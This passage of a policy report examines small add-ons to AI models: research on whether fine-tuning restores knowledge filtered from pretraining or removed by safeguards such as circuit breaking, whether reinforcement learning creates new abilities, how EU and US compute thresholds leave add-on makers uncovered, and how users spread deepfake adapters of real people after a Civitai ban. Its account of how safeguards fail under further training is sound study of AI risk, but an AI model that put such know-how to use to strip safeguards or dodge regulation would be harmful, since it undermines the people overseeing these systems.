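The estimates may be too low. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could memorise many more. But random facts can't be compressed, so for large datasets most of the information must sit in the table of word vectors, which grew with the number of facts and which they also trained. A typical LoRA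 adapter leaves this table frozen, so the result may not carry over to adapters.

### Knowledge that the base model never had

If an add-on can only unlock what is already in the model, it should not be able to supply dangerous knowledge that was removed from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded documents that matched a list of keywords, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. A milder version passed matching documents from the last stage of the data to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

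The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of these questions right, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format without answer choices. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general abilities.

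O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, using LoRA in half the runs and full fine-tuning in the rest. The filtered models substantially resisted this training over all 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

A full fine-tuning run of this size takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly the upper limit for the 26-byte update. With that much computation, the update brought a maths score close to the level of full training. The fine-tuning run made slow progress because the model had to learn the material rather than use what it already knew.

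Another of their experiments separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. The researchers gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles its activations on dangerous topics, and then trained it on unrelated Wikipedia text. The dangerous knowledge quickly came back, so the model must have had it all along. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores.

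But filtering has a large gap, because the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A search tool could therefore supply dangerous information for them to use. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, which limits how much the model adds. None of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

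Filtering pretraining data also seems to keep knowledge out of a model, but not tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can learn it from very little data. If so, a small add-on could change such a tendency in almost any model, filtered or not.

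They expect the main obstacle to be good data rather than the 10,000 steps, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run many more. Creating the public questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Their evidence covers only one subject, one model size and multiple-choice questions. Better attacks might restore the knowledge faster.

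### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning supplies few facts, since its only outside information is usually a score. It could still teach a model to reason in ways it couldn't before. The usual test gives the original model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, then

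pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail on a single try but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Training that only makes the model more reliable raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k for large k unchanged or lowers it. Training that creates new abilities should raise pass@k for large k.

Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models overtook their trained versions once each had hundreds of attempts per problem. With up to 1,024 attempts, only 0 to 1 percent of the problems in two maths tests were solved only by the trained model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model,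 always choosing the likeliest token, got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 randomly sampled attempts.

The result also appears outside mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models assigned hospital stays to diagnosis groups. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@8, and the best score it could reach depended largely on the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

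Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the reasoning models from which their developers had started. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from giving an answer before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often once the model finishes. Reach is the gain from problems on which the original model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse cases. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain was reliability. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only about five (3.5 percent) held up when he drew new attempts or read the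 solutions.

The evidence that training adds capability comes mainly from longer training and from agents, which are models that act in several steps with tools. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to search for information. After three rounds, two attempts by the trained model did better than sixteen by the original. The trained model also scored higher at every number of attempts tested, which we wouldn't expect from sharpening alone. But sixteen attempts are few. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem fails sixteen times in a row 44 percent of the time, and in Yue and colleagues' tests the original models took the lead only after hundreds of attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve.

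Pass@k also has a weakness in the opposite direction, because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. The original model may therefore never have found a valid argument for some of the problems it "can solve." Yang's reading of solutions addresses this better than counting answers does.

We would expect ordinary reinforcement learning to stay close to what the model can already do, because if every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are zero and training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems just beyond a model's ability therefore give no signal, and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can get past this. Yang tried a different remedy on a small scale, giving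 an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems that it almost never solved, but couldn't show that this helped on new problems any more than plain reinforcement learning did.

"Sharpening" is also too simple a description of what training changes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) had a pretrained Qwen3-4B write answers to 120 AIME problems and compared it, token by token, with a version trained with reinforcement learning. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, about 4 percent of the time, the paper substituted the trained model's choice.

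| How the original model wrote its answers | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| On its own | 10.0% |
| Starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, but its own likeliest token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model on its own | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the gain, and the first word alone recovered about a third. Training did more than make the original model pick its most likely choices more often, because then the third row should have come close to the fourth. Sampling whole answers that are likely under the original model didn't recover the gain on AIME either. So the trained model makes some choices that the original usually wouldn't, although the original can write the other 96 percent of the text and carry the argument through. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5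 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while training it to imitate a stronger model installs new ones. The study identified reasoning habits, such as checking a result, as directions in a model's activations. It then added these directions to the original model, using a classifier to decide when each was needed. This recovered about 76 percent of the gap between the original and trained models for reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for imitation. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning caused larger gains in mathematics and larger losses of general knowledge than reinforcement learning on the same problems.

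This would explain why supervised fine-tuning needs much bigger adapters. Solutions from a stronger model carry information that the student lacks, and the adapter has to store it. Most of the evidence points to sharpening in the kind of reinforcement learning that has produced the smallest add-ons, which involves short runs on maths problems with a model of modest size. The evidence is much less informative about long runs on agent tasks, where the published tests use too few attempts to settle the question.

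### Where the risk lies

When an add-on only unlocks an ability, the ability came from the base model's developer, and anyone with the weights may need only a few hundred more bytes to use it. The relevant compute is then what was used to train the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose judging whether a model's weights are safe to release by how much information the model contains about a harmful task. If it contains little, releasing the weights doesn't make the task much easier. But this requires an estimate of how long a program for the task would have to be without the model, and they have no way to make one.

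Even so, unlocking an ability can be a serious change. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, or who finds each attempt expensive. An add-on that raises the success rate to nine in ten makes the model dangerous in practice, whether or not one calls the ability new. The change matters less where software can check the answers, as in programming.

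When the base model lacks the knowledge, the risk comes from the specialist data and the people who have it. They can put the data into an adapter of a few megabytes or give it to the model as text, and either takes very little computation. Solutions written by a stronger model can also supply what the base model lacks, so access to that stronger model can matter more than the size of the base model.

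If long reinforcement learning does create new abilities, the risk shifts towards the training runs. Such a run needs problems that the model can solve at least occasionally, a reliable way to score its answers, and enough computation to generate a great many attempts. The result might still fit in a small adapter, but training it would take far more computation than training the 26-byte update did.

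## How do existing compute rules treat an add-on?

The compute rules of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois put no clear duty on someone who makes an add-on like the 26-byte update for another developer's model. In the EU, that person would have to use about 12,000 times as much compute before the official guidance suggested any duty. In the three US states, they would have to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP themselves. The rules treat the same file differently when the base model's developer makes it.

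### The European thresholds

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under their own name. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and most must also document the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider may argue that its model is an exception because it is less capable than that figure suggests.

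The Act gives no compute figure for the wider class of general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into pictures or video. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. But a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³.

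The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Qwen2.5-7B took 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which puts it in the wider class but well below the threshold for systemic risk. The 26-byte update barely changes that total.

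The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In principle, it could designate a modest model with a powerful add-on. But designation puts duties on the model's provider, and it is unclear who the provider would be if the add-on's maker doesn't count as one.

The Act also allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ figure, and in its *General FAQ* the Commission accepts that it must do so when technology requires it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The figure dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. Raising it would shorten the list of covered models but would not bring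 add-ons into the rules.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Alibaba made the 26-byte update for its own assistant, the updated version would still legally be the same model, and any duties Alibaba had to keep documents current or reassess risks would cover the update.

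A different rule applies to a downstream modifier, someone who changes a general-purpose model that another party supplied. The Commission considers this person the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

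The Commission set a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of new text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would be stricter for those who modify large models. For Qwen2.5-7B, one third of the original compute is enough for ordinary training on 6 trillion tokens. Supervised training of an adapter takes about 4 operations per weight per token instead of 6, so its maker would have to train on 9 trillion tokens to use the same compute.

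The relative limit also rises with the compute used to train the original model. If Alibaba had trained the same model on twice as much text, an outsider could use twice as much compute to modify it without reaching the limit, even though the modification might be no less powerful.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. That limit is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. Qwen has published the figures needed for an estimate, so the fixed limit wouldn't apply to Qwen2.5-7B. If it did, the limit would be about eight times lower than the one based on that estimate.

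### Do several small changes add up?

The guidelines don't specify whether a modifier has to add up the compute used for successive changes. The law firm Orrick points this out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) and advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Act uses cumulative compute to classify models.

The rules are even less clear when different people make the changes. If one person merges an adapter into a model and publishes the result, and a second person trains another adapter on top, the second person's "original model" could be either the developer's version or the first person's. The choice matters for larger adapters, because a series of them can produce a change that no single one could. It makes little difference for the smallest add-ons, since it would take about 12,000 runs like the one for the 26-byte update to reach one third of Qwen's compute.

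Larger modifications could also fall into a gap between the two European thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an outsider trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. But the developer used less than 10²⁵, and the outsider used only 22 percent of the original compute, below the one-third threshold. If the Commission relied on these figures alone, neither would have to notify it.

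### Can a smaller change count?

In principle, a change below one third can still make someone a provider. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indicator of that. The Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases. Orrick also reads compute as one possible criterion among others.

In its FAQ, however, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also expressly allow for a versatile model below 10²³ FLOP to count as general-purpose, but they have no similar provision for a powerful modification below the one-third threshold. The maker of a small adapter therefore has little reason to expect enforcement, but no guarantee against it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third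 criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

Some add-ons barely count as training. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. Making a steering vector by subtracting one set of activations from another updates no parameters, so the count is arguably zero. A soft prompt involves training, but the Commission doesn't specify in its guidelines whether the learned input vectors are parameters of the model.

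The Commission counts more compute when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer must generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, even compute used to generate private training data that it later discarded. This would probably cover the compute a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning, even wrong ones.

### The 26-byte update as a worked example

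Morris and colleagues' run took at most 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if one allows for the arithmetic saved by freezing the model's weights. The guidelines' formula for training, 6 × weights × tokens, makes no such allowance. The run used at most this many tokens (problems × attempts × passes × tokens per attempt):

7,500 × 4 × 3 × 4,096 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁸

The formula's 6 operations per weight per token, plus 2 for writing each token, make 8:

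8 × 7.6 × 10⁹ × 3.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Many answers probably end well before 4,096 tokens, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

| Legal or proposed trigger | FLOP | Multiple of the update's compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU fallback for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 1,500 |
| EU indicator for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4,500 |
| 15 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining (a proposal discussed below) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5,500 |
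| One third of Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining | 2.7 × 10²³ | 12,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 450,000 |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 4.5 million |

All 21 of Morris and colleagues' runs together used at most 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and one third of the original compute is still about 580 times that. A modifier might not have to count every run, because the Commission excludes experiments that contribute only what people learn from them.

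Much heavier training would also stay below the one-third limit. The later stages of DeepSeek-R1's training used about a quarter as much compute as the earlier ones, so an outsider who put the same proportion into someone else's model would still be under the limit.

### Who answers for a small change in Europe

If a modifier passes the limit, its duties depend on the base model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, they cover only the modification, such as documenting the change and summarising the new training data. If the base model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model and manage its risks.

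Neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for a change below the limit. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, even though the provider didn't make the change and may not know about it. Modifiers have no legal duty to tell the provider what they did. Orrick suggests that providers write such a duty into their licences, along with audit rights and limits on what people may change. It also suggests that a modifier who releases the model under their own name or trademark may become the provider even below the limit.

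Licence terms are hard to combine with open release. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but only if anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety, but a provider that demanded audits of everyone who trained an adapter could lose the exemption. The provider would also have no practical way to find them all.

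In the Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider, and the site that hosts the files does not become one. A hobbyist who posts an adapter may fall outside the rules, because the Act covers only models supplied, whether paid or free, in the course of a commercial activity.

Responsibility is clearer when a customer pays for fine-tuning through a developer's online service. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If the developer trains the adapter and keeps it on its own servers, the Commission could treat the change as the developer's.

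### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a "frontier model", defined as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is roughly what European law calls a general-purpose model. The total includes computing power used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer.

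New York uses the same definition in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, part of its RAISE Act, and so does Illinois in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the three laws' thresholds as materially identical. California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois delays some duties until 2028.

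All three laws count later training, however little compute it uses. If a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a version with an adapter is arguably a frontier model too, because the original training compute still counts toward the total. But the laws place their duties on a "frontier developer", and most people who make adapters don't qualify as one.

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute for the model to qualify. Someone who adds 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to another company's model hasn't used 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That list doesn't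 mention fine-tuning, but someone who trains a small adapter isn't covered either, because they haven't used enough compute themselves.

The Illinois wording is slightly looser. *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Since those specifications include the original training run, a lawyer could argue that anyone who fine-tunes a covered model meets them. This reading is strained, because the natural meaning is that the person used the computing power themselves, and because the broader reading would make thousands of hobbyists frontier developers if someone released a covered model's weights.

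The revenue test doesn't cover adapter makers either. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A bank with revenues of $10 billion that trains an adapter for another company's model isn't a frontier developer, so it can't be a large one.

Even if a court accepted the looser reading, a small firm would have few duties. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with contact details, a release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks under it. In California and New York, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking the reporting and transparency duties.

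### Who answers for an add-on to a covered model

If the original developer makes the add-on, the state laws can apply without any new compute threshold. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report before it releases a "substantially modified version" of its model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore decide that a very small adapter needs a report because of what it does, or that it doesn't need one.

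When an outsider makes the add-on, the original developer isn't releasing the modified version, so it has no duty to publish a report on it. Its assessment of the original model may still have to account for such changes. The laws define catastrophic risk to include foreseeable and material risks from a developer's deployment of a frontier model, and deployment includes making the model available for others to modify or combine with software. A large developer that releases its weights would therefore have reason to consider which add-ons people are likely to make.

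The definition excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. Whether this exclusion applies may depend on whether an add-on contains a capability or unlocks one. With a 26-byte file, nearly all the contribution comes from the base model. If an adapter holds a large body of specialist facts, the model's developer could argue that the important contribution came from the adapter. The laws don't say whether an adapter counts as "other software". Even if it does, the developer would have to show that the model's ability to understand and apply those facts wasn't a material contribution.

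The incident rules also fit add-ons poorly. Developers must report unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury. But a steering vector or soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and someone who uses an open-weight model under its licence usually has permission to modify it. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

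Most existing models fall outside the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, with more than 200 projected to do so by 2030. Qwen2.5-7B's training compute is about 1/120 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and no add-on of ordinary size could bring it over.

California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that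 it does. A definition based on effects would make it hard to tell before training, because no one can measure what an add-on does until it has been made.

### New York's abandoned rule for derived models

New York's original RAISE Act had a separate rule for models distilled from a frontier model, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one or its output to get similar capabilities. The rule applied only if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for an ordinary frontier model. The definitions in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer include this rule.

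The old rule accounted for developers obtaining capability from an existing model for much less than that capability costs to create. But it would hardly have affected small add-ons. At Heim and Koessler's price for chip time, about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the run for the 26-byte update would cost roughly $16, or about 1/300,000 of the $5 million limit. The run also used right-or-wrong scores and involved no larger model, so it wasn't distillation.

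### The revoked federal order and the 15 percent proposal

The states' figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order, issued in October 2023, used the figure to decide which models developers had to report to the government, as McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A newer federal order sets up a voluntary scheme and leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

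While the order was in force, lawyers and researchers debated how to count training done after the main run. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examined ways to improve a model with less training compute than a new model would need. They proposed counting one of these, fine-tuning, when it used more than 15 percent of the original model's compute.

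This limit is less than half the European one. Training in the same proportion as DeepSeek-R1's later stages would be above 15 percent but below one third. Ordinary fine-tuning would usually be below both limits, since the largest ordinary case known to Heim and Koessler used 14 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, 15 percent is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5,500 times the compute of the 26-byte update.

A rule of this kind would need a limit of about 0.003 percent to catch that update. Almost every adapter and fine-tuned model would then count, including those that only change a chatbot's tone. No percentage can separate powerful add-ons from trivial ones when both take similar amounts of compute.

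### Stating a gain in units of compute

Legislators could instead ask how much extra training compute an improvement is worth. Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure for this, compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). To calculate it, one finds how much more compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same score:

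compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₀

C₀ is the training compute of the model that receives the improvement, and C₁ is that of a larger but otherwise similar model that reaches the same score without it. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores as well with an add-on as an unmodified model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the add-on has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to improvements such as tools, better prompts and ways of choosing among several answers. Most improved results on the relevant test more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. These 2023 estimates concern the models and methods of that time, so they can't be applied directly to an adapter made today.

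Comparing Qwen2.5 models gives a rough compute-equivalent gain for the smallest adapters. If all the models trained on the same 18 trillion tokens, the 14-billion-parameter model took about twice as much compute as the 7-billion one. The Qwen team reported GSM8K scores of 94.8 percent for the larger model's assistant version and 91.6 percent for the smaller one's. Morris and colleagues reported 95 percent for the smaller model after training 120 numbers, roughly matching the larger model, so the gain is about 2. Their 13-number update scored 91 percent, no better than Qwen's figure for the model without the update, so its gain would be about 1, meaning no improvement.

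The result depends on the starting score. Morris and colleagues measured the untrained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter assistants at 76 percent each. By that measurement, two and a half times as much compute didn't improve the score, so one can't calculate how much would be needed to match the update. The answer format probably lowered both scores, and a larger model wouldn't necessarily fix that.

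If a modifier trained a model for a third longer on ordinary data, reaching the Commission's one-third limit, and this worked as well as adding that compute to the original run, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 1.33. The 120-number adapter may therefore improve the model more on GSM8K than a modification at the limit would, with a tiny fraction of the compute. But the Commission is concerned with the whole model's generality, capabilities and risks, and a gain of 2 in school mathematics may come with no gain, or a loss, on other tasks.

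A regulator could multiply a model's training compute by the add-on's gain and compare the result with an existing threshold. An add-on would need a gain of about 12 to bring Qwen2.5-7B to 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would first have to choose the task, because the same add-on could have a gain of 20 in one subject and 1 in another. It would also need scores from similar models of several sizes, all tested with equally good prompts. It could do the calculation only after someone had made the add-on, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins.

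## What has happened where such files circulate freely?

People have shared add-ons for image models on public websites since 2022, and uploaders don't have to count compute. The most active site, Civitai, had 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 221,304 adapters and learned embeddings on Civitai in January 2025, but only 9,948 full models.

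Many of the most popular files were harmless. The most downloaded, with 594,253 downloads, was a learned embedding that represents flaws the model should avoid, and at least nine of the top 30 were embeddings. Others added detail or imitated ink painting. But the sixth most downloaded, with 363,060 downloads, was an adapter for making people appear naked, and several more of the top 30 were pornographic.

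### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many of these files imitate real people. The researchers collected the records of every Civitai model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity", up to December 2024, but did not generate any images. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. LoRA adapters made up 80 percent of the models.

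Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. More than 1,000 of the models had tags connecting the person depicted to Instagram, and the "celebrity" label was loose enough to include one such person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 versions of two open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded files and labelled the rest by hand from names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, including 18 percent of those on Civitai and 4 percent of those on Hugging Face. Of these 2,080, 96 percent depicted women. New uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December people were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month.

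A fairly small group did much of the uploading. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one model, while one uploader had posted 975. Tips for all the models came to about $1,500, so few people can have uploaded them for the tips.

The study has stronger evidence that the models were made to depict real people than that they were made for sexual images. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1 percent were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages while still allowing models that could make them, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. Download counts don't show how many people used a file or what they made with it. The study also missed anything people shared privately.

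Wagner and Cetinic got almost the same total by a different method, using Civitai's own flag for models of real people. The flag was on 33,804 adapters, or 15 percent of those on the site. They asked three language models to identify the people depicted and kept a name only if at least two agreed. This gave 8,243 different people, most often actors. The method can identify only people with some public record, so it leaves out private individuals.

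People also paid for such files. Civitai let users post a "bounty", a request with a reward in the site's own currency. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, most of them for add-ons. They checked possible cases by hand and confirmed that 323 bounties, about 7 percent, were for depictions of real people, mostly famous women. Some were for explicit material, which the site's rules prohibited.

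### Payment companies force a ban

In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find. Its card processor still dropped it, and from May 23 users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

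That month Civitai banned models of real people altogether. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company cited the payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cetinic note that people in the United Kingdom lost access to the site in 2025.

Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Neither research team had counted that many, but at 2,400 new models a month, the total would have reached about 46,000 by May.

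Some users prepared for the ban by organising on the chat service Discord and downloading models before Civitai removed them. They uploaded the copies to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and a separate website matched the old names to the new addresses. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. That is up to a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, and the group was still adding files. Hugging Face didn't answer the reporter's questions.

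### What later counts show

A year after the ban, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) made a broader count in *Monet*. They searched eight sites using 99 keywords based on the sites' own rules, and had a language model classify what each model's page advertised. By May 31, 2026, they had found 23,947 image models whose pages advertised something that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. LoRA adapters made up 95 percent, and only 935 of the models were for depicting real people.

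| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Civitai adapters with the site's real-person flag | 33,804 |
| 404 Media | After the May 2025 ban | Models Civitai had deleted | At least 50,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | Models found by keyword on eight sites | 935 |

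These counts don't establish a fall of 97 percent, because the first two included every model with a certain label, while Wang and colleagues counted only models that matched their keywords. Their search would miss a file called "Test model" with no description, and people got around the ban by hiding files this way. They call their figure a lower bound. Still, models that openly offer a real person's likeness have probably become much scarcer on the main sites, although a determined user can still get many of the old files.

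Wang and colleagues also found 8,318 of the harmful models listed on an archive site that links to models stored elsewhere and publishes no content rules. Its listings surged on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. At least 997 of the listed models were still available through the archive after Civitai had removed them. Many of the linked files were on Hugging Face, in 942 collections uploaded by only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of these collections had no description or an empty one, which makes harmful files harder for users to recognise and report. Hugging Face relies heavily on such reports.

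The rule change hardly affected new uploads of harmful models to Civitai, which fell from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. These counts overstate the failure, because Wang and colleagues counted a model as harmful if any one site's rules covered it. Only three of the seven sites that publish rules restrict the largest category, sexualised poses and props. More than a third of the models involved copyright or trademark problems, such as cartoon characters.

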